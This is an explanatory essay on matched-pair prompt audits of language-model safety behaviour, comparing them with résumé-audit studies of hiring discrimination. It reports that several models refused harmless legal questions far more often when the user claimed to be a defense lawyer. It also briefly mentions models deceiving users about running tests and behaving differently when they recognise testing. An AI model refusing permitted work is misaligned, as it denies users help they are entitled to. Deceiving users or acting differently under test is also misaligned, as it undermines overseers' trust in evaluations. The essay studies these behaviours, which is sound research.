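# What matched-pair prompt audits can establish about model safety behavior

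## What a matched-pair audit is, in hiring and in prompting

In a matched-pair prompt audit, the auditor writes two prompts that differ in one deliberate respect, such as who the user claims to be, sends both to a language model, and compares how safely it responds to each. The design comes from research on hiring discrimination, in which investigators send employers fictitious job applications that differ in one trait and count the replies.

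*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) built matched pairs from 1,000 harmless questions that touch on violence, sex or crime. Each question was sent once as written and once with the opening words "I am a defense lawyer" to four models small enough for a law office to run on its own computers. Three of the four refused significantly more often when the user claimed to be a lawyer, and claiming to be counsel at a national supreme court led to even more refusals on average. The fourth model, Qwen 3, refused only 21 of the 1,000 plain questions, and its refusal rate barely changed. Results were similar for some models on real court documents. Llama 3.1 refused 18.8% of English paragraphs from Swiss judgments without the supreme-court claim and 69.0% with it.

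So the added words changed the models' behavior, but it is harder to say which feature of the words mattered. Besides stating a profession, the phrase lengthens the prompt, brings up criminal law, and looks a little like the preambles people write to talk a model out of its rules. Hiring researchers have spent decades on the same kind of problem.

### From live testers to paper applicants

The early hiring studies used live testers rather than written applications. Gaddis (2018), in *Audit Studies*, traces the method to activists and private organizations in the 1940s and 1950s, and the first large published study to England in the late 1960s. The researchers in that study doubted that employers and landlords would tell the truth in interviews about their own discrimination, so they sent out trios of applicants (usually a white English person, a white immigrant and a black applicant) and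 recorded how each fared. The first résumé audit, a field experiment with fictitious written applications, followed in Britain in 1969, when two researchers mailed 256 applications to 128 job postings. Live testing still remained the norm for another three decades. The best-known American examples came from the Urban Institute, a research organization whose testers completed almost 300 job audits in Chicago and San Diego in 1989 and nearly 450 in Chicago and Washington the next year.

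Critics found two faults in the live version, one of which was the testers' own behavior. Neumark (2012) recounts in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* that the Urban Institute's trainers told testers about "the pervasive problem of discrimination in the United States" before sending them out. Testers who expect a cold reception may unintentionally behave in ways that cause one.

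The other fault was imperfect matching. Researchers paired testers on height, weight, age, dialect, dress and hairstyle, and coached them for days, but interviewers could still see many differences between them. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, add that the expense of live testing made this worse, because researchers could afford only a few pairs of testers and a single badly matched pair could largely determine the result.

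Written applications cost less than in-person audits and remove differences in the applicants' manner and appearance, which answered both complaints. They did not answer a further objection from the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman, about groups whose unobserved qualities vary by different amounts.

### The 2004 résumé experiment

Bertrand and Mullainathan's study became the standard reference for the paper version. They took real résumés from two job-search websites, removed the names and contact details, and moved Boston résumés to Chicago and Chicago résumés to Boston by swapping in local schools and employers. They sorted the résumés into a stronger and a weaker pool. They then picked first names that were far more common in one racial group than in the other on Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979. Finally, they asked people in public places in Chicago what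 race each name suggested, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African-American by frequency but which many people did not associate with African-Americans.

Between July 2001 and May 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs. They sent four résumés to most advertisements, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly chose which résumé in each pair got the African-American name. An employer therefore never saw the same résumé under two names. The comparison is still fair because random assignment across 4,870 résumés gave the two groups the same qualifications on average.

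Bertrand and Mullainathan found that employers called back 9.65% of applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with African-American-sounding names. Applicants with White-sounding names were therefore 50% more likely to get a callback, and the difference of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the effect of eight more years of work experience. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for applicants with White-sounding names, but only from 6.19% to 6.70% for those with African-American-sounding names, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

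Individual names varied a good deal within each group:

| Group | Lowest callback rate | Highest callback rate |
|---|---|---|
| White women | Emily, 7.9% | Carrie and Kristen, 13.1% |
| African-American women | Aisha, 2.2% | Ebony, 9.6% |
| White men | Todd, 5.9% | Brad, 15.9% |
| African-American men | Rasheed, 3.0% | Jermaine, 9.6% |

Résumés with the names Ebony and Jermaine got callbacks at a higher rate than those with the name Emily. Each woman's name appeared on only about 200 résumés and each man's on about 70, so chance could produce much of the variation between names. For every group except African-American women, the data were consistent with all the names in the group having the same effect.

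The two economists concluded that employers still treated applicants differently by race, and that training programs alone might not close the gap if employers reward Black applicants' credentials so little. They were less sure why. Neither main economic theory, prejudice or the use of race as a proxy for skill, explained all their results, and they suggested that some employers might stop reading at the name. They also conceded that, strictly speaking, they had measured the effect of how a name sounds.

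### The same design run on models

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen language models in the role of employer. It followed the design of a résumé audit, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022), which sent about 83,000 applications to large American companies and found that distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues used the same name lists, method for building work histories, mix of Fortune 500 firms and four Black-White pairs per job. With 6,006 real job postings, this gave 24,024 pairs for each model.

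Auditing a model instead of employers required some other changes and allowed others. Kline and colleagues randomized schools, past jobs and layouts separately for each application, and left a day or two between pairs so that employers would not notice the experiment. A model that receives each profile separately can't compare the two, so Gao and colleagues submitted them that way and made them identical except for the name. They told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screen, instead of waiting thirty days for a phone call or an e-mail.

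The table gives five of the fourteen results. The gap is the "yes" rate for White names minus the rate for Black names, in percentage points. The last two columns count flips, which are pairs whose members got different answers.

| Model | Overall "yes" rate | Gap | Flips favoring the White name | Flips favoring the Black name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 91% | +2.12 | 953 | 443 |
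| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 13% | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 78% | −0.14 | 871 | 904 |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 65% | −1.60 | 511 | 895 |

Pairs that get the same answer twice cancel out, so the gap is the difference between the two kinds of flip divided by the number of pairs. For GPT-3.5-turbo that is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12%. Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether chance could produce such an uneven split. The test statistic is calculated by subtracting one from the difference between the two counts, squaring the result and dividing by the total number of flips. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The value is about 186 for GPT-3.5-turbo and about 0.5 for GPT-oss-120b.

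GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that favored White names. Of the thirteen later models, seven clearly favored Black names, two did so too weakly to remain significant after correction for testing fourteen models, and four showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between model generations, but only one model represents the earlier generation.

They also write that GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is larger than the one in the field experiment, which they give as 1.6 points. But Kline and colleagues report a gap of 2.1 points, which matches GPT-3.5-turbo's. The match means less than it seems to, because employers contacted about 24% of applicants, while GPT-3.5-turbo's answer was yes for 91%.

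Other audits of this kind have had different results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports in its survey of earlier work that Vohra and Ravikiran changed only the name in hiring, lending and medical-triage cases, and that none of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction. Asking the model to rank candidates instead of rating them affected the results about as much as the demographic differences did.

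The direction of the gap between men and women can also depend on the output requested. In Gao and colleagues' data, GPT-4o-mini answered yes for women 1.85 points more often than for men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked the same model to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, and its estimates averaged $899 higher for the male versions. The two studies did not vary the same thing, though, because the male and female versions in the salary study differed in more than the name, describing men as "decisive" and women as "empathetic".

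### Prompts, samples and safety outcomes

A prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers. It often starts with a system prompt, in which whoever runs the service sets the model's role and rules. The user's message follows. The instruction to act as a hiring manager was a system prompt. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) used the stock system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and put the difference in the user's message, which included "I'm White Male and a Sales Executive" in one version and "I'm Black Male" with the same job in another. The words that change between versions are the cue, and the text they share is the base prompt.

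Models write their answers a token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model gives every possible next token i a score z_i, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The model then samples, meaning it draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Raising the temperature, T, makes the probabilities more even, while as T approaches zero, the chance of drawing the highest-scoring token approaches 100%. At ordinary temperatures, the same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next, even though no cue has changed.

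Gao and colleagues, like Kucherenko and colleagues, set the temperature to zero, which removes the random draw but also hides how much a new name changes the probability of "yes". A change from 49% to 51% flips the recorded answer, while a change from 55% to 95% leaves it the same.

Most safety audits measure whether the model refuses to do what the user asked. Whether refusal is good behavior depends on the request. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Researchers have built large test sets to measure it, including OR-Bench, which has 80,000 prompts that look toxic but are benign. The defense-lawyer questions came from OR-Bench. The opposite failure is harmful compliance, which means helping with a request the model should have declined. An auditor can also compare how often a model writes insecure code, such as a login page that an attacker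 can break into, or deceives the user, for instance by reporting that a test passed when it never ran the test.

For a single base prompt, let p(lawyer) be the probability that the model refuses it with the lawyer phrase and p(plain) the probability that the model refuses it without the phrase. The causal effect of the cue on that prompt, called the item-level effect, is p(lawyer) − p(plain). The group-level effect is the average of the item-level effects over many base prompts. A hiring researcher can estimate only the average, because an employer who has read a résumé under Emily's name cannot then read the same résumé for the first time under Lakisha's.

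An auditor can give a model each version of a request a hundred times and estimate directly how likely a given response is to each, because in a new conversation, with any memory feature switched off, the model has no record of earlier requests. The auditor also controls every word of the model's input, but only if the auditor runs the model. A hiring researcher can't control the competing applications or the mood of the person reading them. Companies that offer models over the internet may add their own instructions or filters, which is one reason Kucherenko and colleagues ran theirs locally.

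### Disputes that carry over

Repetition and control do not solve every problem that affected the résumé audits. One that remains is signal confounding, in which a cue conveys something besides the property it is meant to signal. In the résumé audits, a name could suggest social class as well as race. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5's refusals varied with the sports team the user claimed to support, and that teams with more conservative fans produced more conservative patterns of refusal. The model apparently treated a cue about sport as a cue about politics. Haq and Saldías found that users who said they were Black met more refusals, while requests phrased in African American English met almost none. These opposite effects suggest that at least one of the cues conveyed something besides race.

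Ecological validity is the extent to which results on test prompts hold for the prompts a model receives in ordinary use. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that newspaper advertisements are only one route to a job, and that a callback is not an offer. The version of their experiment run on models is further from real hiring, since Gao and colleagues' prompt described each job by firm, title, place and date, and required a one-word verdict. On prompts that state the user's identity, Haq and Saldías point out that people rarely say "I am a Black male" before asking a question.

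An average gap near zero can hide many changed answers in individual pairs. GPT-oss-120b has almost no racial gap, and by the usual test it treats the two groups alike. Yet switching the name changed its answer in 2,803 of 24,024 pairs (about 12%), with the changes split almost evenly between the two directions. The model may respond to race in ways that depend on the job and cancel out overall, or any small edit to those profiles might have changed as many answers. One answer per prompt isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

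## Stating what the comparison is meant to show

How much evidence an audit needs depends on what the auditor wants to conclude from it. Take the harmless question "How do forensic examiners tell a stab wound from a cut?" An auditor sends it to a model once as it stands and once after the words "I am a defense lawyer." The model answers the plain version and refuses the lawyer's version. From this the auditor might draw any of four conclusions, in rising order of strength:

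1. The single-prompt claim: adding these words changes how this model responds to this question.
2. The wording claim: adding words of this kind changes how the model responds to questions of this kind.
3. The property claim: the model responds differently because the user claims to be a defense lawyer, and not because of something else about the words.
4. The ordinary-use claim: the model treats lawyers differently when they use it in their work.

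Unless the temperature is zero, two answers are too few even for the single-prompt claim, since they may differ by chance. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates this mistake with an extreme case, an imaginary program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time the program trades and hides the fact, which looks like deceit, although nothing in it favors lying. Running each prompt many times guards against mistaking chance for a real difference. If the model refuses the plain version in 4 runs out of 100 and the lawyer's version in 31, the added words almost certainly made the difference, and the single-prompt claim doesn't have to explain why.

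The wording claim requires many questions and several phrasings. The effect might depend on the word "stab", or on "I am" as opposed to "I work as". Kucherenko and colleagues put the same phrase in front of 1,000 questions, so their evidence is stronger on variety of questions than of phrasings. Their supreme-court version changed the phrasing but also raised the claimed rank. The auditor must also show that harmless rewordings of similar length change fewer answers.

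To support the property claim, the auditor has to find out which feature of the wording causes the refusals. If the model is reacting to the mention of criminal law rather than to the user's profession, a juror or a crime novelist would get the same refusals. Evidence for the property claim might be that "I am a crime novelist" has no such effect, while an e-mail signature from a law firm does.

The claim about ordinary use depends on the model, the users, and any instructions or filters a service adds. Real lawyers may seldom introduce themselves, and they may ask about documents instead of typing one-line questions. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes that someone is testing it. Kucherenko and colleagues came closer to ordinary use with their Swiss court judgments, which are the sort of text a law office might submit.

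An auditor can sometimes reach a conclusion about ordinary use without settling the property claim. If a company's service often refuses messages that begin "I am a defense lawyer", its customers have a problem regardless of which feature of the words causes the refusals. The property claim matters more to someone who wants to fix the problem, or to predict how the service will respond to users who describe themselves with different words.

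### One property, many wordings

Medical researchers have the same difficulty with treatments that come in several versions. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, use the example of surgery. If surgeons differ in skill, "the effect of surgery" on a given patient has no single value, because it depends on who operates. It has a single value only under a condition called treatment variation irrelevance:

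Y_j(a, k) = Y_j(a, k′) for every j, every a, and all versions k and k′ of a

Here Y_j(a, k) is the outcome for patient j after treatment a in version k. In a prompt audit, j is the base prompt, a is the user's stated identity, k is the wording that conveys it, and Y can be the probability that the model refuses. The effect of "being a lawyer" on refusals is well defined only if every way of conveying that the user is a lawyer produces the same refusal probability.

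The condition applies to the other arm too. "Not a lawyer" could mean a plumber, a prosecutor or someone who gives no occupation. The plain questions Kucherenko and colleagues used mentioned no occupation, so their experiment compared users who say they are lawyers with users who say nothing about themselves. It can't show whether a self-described plumber would have been refused just as often.

VanderWeele and Hernan add that the version may matter for one outcome but not for another. For example, two ways of claiming to be a lawyer might produce the same number of refusals but answers of very different lengths.

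Haq and Saldías found opposite effects for stated race and for dialect, which is good evidence that the condition fails for some identities. If both cues count as ways of conveying that the user is Black, then the user's being Black has no single effect on refusals, and even the direction of the effect depends on the wording.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that the problem affects every audit of this kind, because a prompt can convey a property to a language model only through particular words. Each edit is therefore a compound treatment that changes both the property of interest and the words that convey it. The auditor knows exactly which tokens changed, but not how else the edit changed the model's interpretation of the prompt.

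Yang and colleagues apply three remedies from causal inference to prompts. The simplest is to specify the treatment more narrowly. VanderWeele and Hernan give the example of studying surgery by one particular surgeon. Similarly, an auditor can study the effect of beginning a message with exactly "I am a defense lawyer" instead of nothing. That effect is well defined, but an auditor can infer little from it about lawyers who introduce themselves differently.

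A better comparison phrase can also narrow the treatment. "I am a court reporter" is about as long as "I am a defense lawyer", and both state an occupation and bring up the courts. If a model responds differently to these two phrases, that difference has fewer possible explanations than a difference between a prompt with either phrase and a prompt with neither.

Sometimes the auditor can only correct a pair's label. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, set out a protocol for testing how models treat Iraq's regional and religious communities. Some of their pairs were meant to compare governorates (Iraq's provinces) but set Maysan, in the Arab region, against Erbil, in the Kurdish region, so they changed ethnicity along with place. Alseelawi and Aljumaily relabeled these pairs "ethno-regional" and planned new ones within the Arab region to measure the effect of governorate alone.

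Another remedy is to vary the wording and show that the effect stays about the same. The auditor might write twenty ways of claiming to be a defense lawyer and report the effect of each. But agreement among them is persuasive only if the wordings differ in the features that might confound the result. If all twenty mention criminal defense, the auditor can't tell whether the model is responding to the profession or the subject. Some wordings should convey the profession without the subject, such as a lawyer's e-mail signature, and others the subject without the profession.

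If the effects differ, the auditor can still estimate an average over wordings. VanderWeele and Hernan point out that a patient who can't choose the surgeon may care most about the average result over the surgeons who might operate. A company is in much the same position, since it can't choose how lawyers introduce themselves. The average depends on how much weight each wording gets, as these invented numbers show:

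| How the user conveys being a lawyer | Change in refusal rate (percentage points) | Share of lawyers who do it |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a defense lawyer" | +25 | 10% |
| "My client is charged with..." | +5 | 30% |
| Legal vocabulary only | −1 | 60% |

If each wording counts equally, the average effect is (25 + 5 − 1) / 3, or about 9.7 points. If each wording is weighted by how often lawyers use it, the average is 0.1 × 25 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.6 × (−1), or 3.4 points. Both averages are correct, but only the second estimates the average effect on lawyers as a group. An auditor who reports an average should state which wordings it covers and how much weight each one gets.

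Yang and colleagues used a version of this remedy in their own tests, comparing the effect of changing a patient's gender with the effect of harmless rewording. They describe the result as an average over the wordings they used, not as the effect of gender itself.

### The objection that race is not detachable

Some critics of résumé audits think no choice of wording could isolate the effect of race. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that race is not a trait that an experimenter can change while keeping everything else about a person the same. Her title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white makeup to find out how New York treats a white man. A shopkeeper gives him a free newspaper, which she supposes he would have had to pay for without the makeup.

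Kohler-Hausmann's argument starts from the view that race is a social category produced by slavery, segregation and other institutions. Skin color and names are signs of the category, and its history also affects what other facts about a person mean. Suppose a researcher gives a Black and a white applicant the same high school diploma. Because American cities neglected the schools in Black neighborhoods, an employer may read the diploma differently depending on who holds it. The employer then does not see two applicants who differ only in race, even though the rest of their résumés match. Her argument therefore does not rest on the practical difficulty of changing someone's race, which researchers can get around with makeup or a different name on a résumé.

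A researcher could try to correct for this by choosing credentials that employers would read in the same way. Kohler-Hausmann replies that this means undoing the consequences of racial inequality one credential at a time, until only a physical difference remained. An employer who disliked that difference alone would be irrational, like one who dislikes freckles, but without the social history there would be no reason to call the dislike racial discrimination.

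She still considers audits valuable. She thinks they reveal discrimination because their design embodies a widely shared moral judgment that applicants who present these credentials should get the same response whatever their race.

A common answer is that an audit measures the effect of perceived race, since the researcher changes what the employer believes about the applicant rather than the applicant. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, reply with a story about an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. She shows people a woman who moves her lips and waves a stick, in one version with a pointed hat and warts and in the other without them. In the first version the viewers see a witch casting a spell with a wand, and in the second they see an ordinary woman waving a branch and talking to herself. The hat and warts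 change what the viewers think the woman is doing as well as what kind of woman they think she is.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this to prosecutors. Suppose a file records an arrest in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighborhood of Brooklyn. A prosecutor may find the location unsurprising for a Black arrestee and surprising for a white one, so giving both files the same location introduces another difference between them. The usual formula for the effect of perceived race compares Y(b, x) with Y(w, x), where b and w are the perceived races and x is the rest of the file. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that this treats x as meaning the same thing whatever the perceived race, and they write bx and wx for what the prosecutor perceives.

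They argue that no one can infer discrimination from a gap without a view about which similarities entitle people to equal treatment. If prosecutors charge white arrestees more often than Black arrestees with the same number of prior arrests, whether this is discrimination against white people depends on whether prosecutors may take into account that the police arrest Black people more readily.

### Replies, and how they apply to a text edit

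The philosopher Weinberger (2021), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, defends résumé audits as causal tests. In his view, Bertrand and Mullainathan changed a signal, the name on the résumé, rather than race or anyone's perceptions. A reader of their study doesn't need to know how many people sat on each hiring committee or what they were thinking.

Weinberger thinks "the effect of race" is ambiguous because it could refer to many different changes, which would have different effects. An experimenter might alter a person's appearance or how others see that person, and one can even imagine changing whether the person lives in a society with racial disparities. Swapping names is one definite change, and it is informative about race because people treat the names as a reliable signal of race. He agrees with the critics that the experiment alone can't establish whether something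 counts as a signal of race, which is partly a sociological and moral question.

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, propose a different way to study race experimentally. They treat race as a bundle of elements, some of which a researcher can vary, and describe two designs. The first measures the effect of exposing someone to a racial cue, as a résumé audit does, and the second varies one element within a single racial group. A prompt audit using the second design might describe every user as Black and change only the dialect.

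Weinberger objects that the proposal to treat race as a bundle of elements gives no rule for deciding which elements belong in it. He also thinks a name is a proxy for race, not a part of it. Names can be a proxy for social class too, so calling a name a racial cue does not establish what an employer or a model infers from it. Still, the proposal suits prompt audits well because it encourages auditors to report the effects of dialect, stated identity and name separately instead of combining them as "race".

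The objection has little force against the single-prompt and wording claims. A prompt has no race, and no life history that a different race would have changed. Haq and Saldías could change "White" to "Black" and leave every other character in place, so a reliable difference in refusals between the two versions is an effect of that change.

The objection is much stronger against the property claim. A language model's internal representation of each word depends on the words that came before, so identical text can have a different meaning to the model in each prompt. Like the arrest in Brownsville, the question about stab wounds can change meaning with its context. It probably concerns a case if it follows "I am a defense lawyer", but without those words it might come from a student, a novelist or someone planning an attack.

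This does not necessarily invalidate the audit, but the auditor has to decide whether to count the change in meaning as part of the effect. Someone who wants to know how the model treats lawyers should count it, since the model will interpret real lawyers' questions the same way. To learn whether the model distrusts the profession itself, the auditor should state in both versions that the question concerns a criminal case, so that the speaker's role is the main remaining difference.

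The objection is also stronger for some cues than for others. Models learn from human writing, in which words for race have many historical associations. A claim to be a lawyer has fewer, and a change in date format has almost none. For cues about race or religion, it is safest to report the effect of the cue and argue separately for any conclusion about the group.

### Whether the difference ought to matter

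Even a well-supported property claim does not show whether the model did anything wrong. Yang and colleagues changed the gender in 100 patient descriptions and asked two versions of Llama 3.1, "Is this patient male?" The smaller model's answer flipped in 87% of the pairs and the larger one's in 96%. A perfect model would have changed its answer every time. They ran this test to check that their method could detect a strong effect. Their main tests used questions about treatment, from a data set that excluded conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer, where a patient's sex properly affects the answer. Yang and colleagues say that their method measures how sensitive a model is to an attribute, not whether that sensitivity is appropriate.

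A gap in refusals is evidence of a fault when the difference between the prompts should not matter. Alseelawi and Aljumaily's protocol includes differential refusal pairs, their term for two legitimate requests that differ only in the group they mention. The auditor records whether the model answered each one. Before accepting a pair, a reviewer reads the request with the group removed and must be certain that a well-behaved model would answer it. The reviewer must also confirm that naming one group instead of the other does not make the request less legitimate.

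This legitimacy test rules out some tempting pairs. Alseelawi and Aljumaily write no refusal pairs about Iraq's political history, because the political framing is the variable in those pairs and a reviewer can't judge the request without it. They also have a rule against pairing requests for the same knowledge about two communities if one community publishes it and the other defines it as private. If a model declined only the request about the second community, the refusal might reflect respect for that community's privacy rather than bias.

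People can disagree about whether a pair passes. When the two engineers reviewed their first 58 test items, Aljumaily objected that naming a religious sect in a refusal pair changes how legitimate the request is. They left the disagreement open for a later audit. They have not yet run the protocol on any model, so they don't know how often a model would treat the two prompts in such a pair differently.

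The defense-lawyer pairs pass the legitimacy test easily because the questions are harmless whoever asks them, so the extra refusals count as a fault. If the questions were about the lethal dose of a drug, a user's claim to be a nurse might be a good reason to answer more fully, even though the model can't verify it.

A gap of zero doesn't show that a model is behaving well either, since a model that refuses every request treats all groups alike. Alseelawi and Aljumaily therefore require auditors to publish the response rate next to every measure of symmetry.

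XSTest, a test suite that Röttger and colleagues published in 2024, contrasts safe requests that sound dangerous with unsafe requests in similar words. A model should explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, but not how to kill a person. The desired result is therefore a large gap between the refusal rates for safe and unsafe requests, and a small gap is a failure. If both rates are high, the model is over-refusing, and if both are low, it is complying with harmful requests.

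A large gap on such pairs shows that the model distinguishes the two requests, but it may do so for a poor reason. A model that refuses whenever "kill" appears near a word for a person would get the Python pair right, but it would also refuse to explain how to kill a guard in a video game. Compound treatments are therefore a problem even when the auditor wants the model to respond to the difference.

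Anthropic's evaluation of political even-handedness, published in 2025, pairs prompts that approach the same disputed topic from opposite political positions. One prompt might ask for the case for the Democratic approach to health care, and the other for the case for the Republican approach. The evaluation compares the depth and quality of the two answers and checks whether the model acknowledges opposing views and whether it refuses.

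Paired requests for essays on opposing political sides are not strictly matched, even when only one word differs, because they call for different arguments and evidence. If the model writes a weaker essay for one side, the cause may be political bias or a shortage of good material for that side. The auditor needs some independent standard for how good each essay could have been, and the other essay is only a rough substitute.

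Equal treatment is a reasonable standard for mirror-image pairs when the dispute is mainly about values, but a worse one when it is about facts. In their first round of tests, Alseelawi and Aljumaily exclude factual questions on which serious sources disagree, because auditors would have to decide who is right to score the answers. When the evidence clearly favors one side, equal treatment can be a fault. For example, a request to argue that vaccines cause autism and a request to argue that they do not would form a mirror-image pair, but a model that made both cases equally convincing would mislead the user who asked for the first.

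## Choosing the words that carry the difference

The names in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment may suggest social class as well as race, a problem called signal confounding. Researchers have argued ever since about how much of the callback gap is due to class.

### What a name conveys besides race

Birth certificates show which parents choose which names. Fryer and Levitt (2003), in *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names*, used the records of every child born in California from 1961 to 2000, more than sixteen million births, and scored each name:

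score = 100 × Pr(name | Black) / [Pr(name | Black) + Pr(name | White)]

Pr(name | Black) is the share of Black children who receive the name. A name that is equally common among Black and White children scores 50, and one that is four times as common among Black children scores 80. The average score for Black children rose from 60.9 in the 1960s to 71.0 in the 1990s. By then more than 40% of Black girls had a name that no White girl born in California that year received.

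This change began in the early 1970s and was greatest in segregated neighborhoods, while about a quarter of Black parents moved toward names that White parents also used. By the 1980s and 1990s, a Black newborn's name had become a strong signal of the family's economic position. Fryer and Levitt found that distinctively Black names predicted family background even after adjusting for the kind of facts found on a résumé. An employer might therefore pass over Lakisha because her name suggests a poor upbringing, not only because it suggests that she is Black.

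Fryer and Levitt found no sign that a Black name in itself harms its bearer later in life. In the published version (2004), they more cautiously report no negative relationship after controlling for a child's circumstances at birth. This is compatible with the résumé audits, because an employer who discriminates by race will see the applicant's race at the interview anyway. A name can therefore keep someone from getting a callback without changing who gets the job.

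To answer the objection that employers were reacting to class, Bertrand and Mullainathan looked up how many mothers in Massachusetts had finished high school for each name in their experiment. The Black names came from less educated mothers than the White ones, but mothers' education also varied among names within each race. Mothers of Black children named Kenya or Jamal had much more schooling than mothers of those named Latonya or Leroy. If employers were reacting to class, names with better-educated mothers should have received more callbacks. Instead, the correlation was negative in all four groups of names, though never strong enough to rule out chance. One might also expect a better address to help applicants with Black names more than those with White names if it corrected an assumption about class, but it did not.

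With only nine names in each group, the test by mothers' education is weak. It also relies on who actually bears a name, while employers act on their impressions. In a 2017 survey, *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis asked people which race they associated with a series of names. They were less likely to perceive a name as Black if highly educated Black mothers favored it (Jalen or Nia, for example) than if less educated Black mothers did (DaShawn or Tanisha). The names that signal race most clearly therefore tend to signal lower class too, so Bertrand and Mullainathan may have strengthened the class signal by dropping names that people in Chicago did not recognize as Black.

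### Keeping other beliefs equal

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give a condition that a cue must meet if a researcher wants to attribute its effect to the property under study. They call it information equivalence:

B_i(Z_i = 1) = B_i(Z_i = 0) for every i

Z_i is the version of the text that person i reads, and B_i is what that person believes about the background, meaning relevant facts that the property itself does not bring about. In a prompt audit, i is the base prompt and B_i is what the model infers about the user and the request apart from the property. Medical training is part of being a nurse, so a model may infer it from "I'm a nurse" without spoiling the comparison. If the model also infers that the user is a woman, the condition fails. (Treatment variation irrelevance, by contrast, is about different wordings of the same property.)

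The condition fails easily. In July 2015 Dafoe and colleagues asked 3,080 Americans about a country that was building nuclear weapons, telling some that it was a democracy and others that it was not. Besides support for an attack, they asked about ten background facts, such as the country's region, wealth, religion and trade. These questions were about the country ten years earlier, so that respondents would be less likely to treat the answers as results of its form of government. In the simplest version of the text, the two groups differed significantly on all ten. People who read "democracy" pictured a richer, whiter, more Christian country that was more likely to be an American ally. Those who opposed an attack may have done so because they assumed the country was an ally.

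Telling respondents to think of the country in the abstract did not help. Adding details about trade, alliances and military strength narrowed the differences in beliefs about those and closely related subjects, but not about religion, race or region. A story in which chance decided whether the country stayed a democracy worked best. In the story, an officer shoots the president of a fragile democracy, and either the president dies and the army takes over, or the president and the democracy both survive. These changes did not overturn the original finding in this case, since respondents were less supportive of attacking a democracy in every version of the text.

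Dafoe and colleagues also looked at names, using a study of support for welfare applicants called Emily or Latoya. When they added a rating of the applicant's work, respondents' beliefs about Emily's and Latoya's work history and criminal record became more alike. Beliefs about whether the applicant grew up poor and whether she would soon have another child still differed by name.

Survey respondents appear to fill gaps in a description with whatever usually accompanies the stated details in the real world, so a researcher can list the likely confounders in advance. That list is a good start for a prompt audit, but it will be incomplete because a model learns from text, and what people write about differs from what is common in the world.

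### Traits that writers leave out

Writers state some traits and leave others for the reader to assume. American writers are more likely to specify "female CEO" than "male CEO", and "Black president" than "White president". Linguists call the stated traits marked and the assumed ones unmarked.

Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, put six racial labels into templates such as "A ___ cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics." They trained eleven models to classify sentences as positive, neutral or negative. For each label, they measured how often a model mistook a positive or neutral sentence for a negative one, then subtracted the average rate across all six labels.

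On the largest mix of sentiments, most of the models made this mistake significantly more often when the sentence said "White", and every model was significantly less likely to mistake such a sentence for a positive one. Several models showed a similar pattern for sentences about African Americans. Four of the models gave much the same results when Kohankhaki and colleagues skipped the special training and just asked them for the sentiment.

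Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect that the models' apparent bias against White people in these results is an artifact. Writers seldom mention that someone is White, so "a White cartoonist" is unusual text, and a model may make more errors on unusual text. They did not test whether errors increase as phrases become rarer. "A Pacific Islander cartoonist" is surely a rare phrase too, so if their explanation is right, it should cause similar errors. Alternatively, the word "White" may have picked up negative associations because writers who do mention whiteness are often writing about racial conflict.

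These models are all old, from RoBERTa, released in 2019, to members of the OPT, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, none later than 2024. They were also base models, which have not had the later training that teaches a model to refuse. The largest difference between any two groups in the rate of false negatives fell from 20.7 percentage points in Llama-2-13B to 2.0 in Llama-3-8B, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to current systems. The warning about design still applies, because "I am White" is also a racial cue, and possibly a more unusual one than "I am Black". An audit that compares only those two statements can miss an increase in refusals that both cause.

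### Stated identity and dialect

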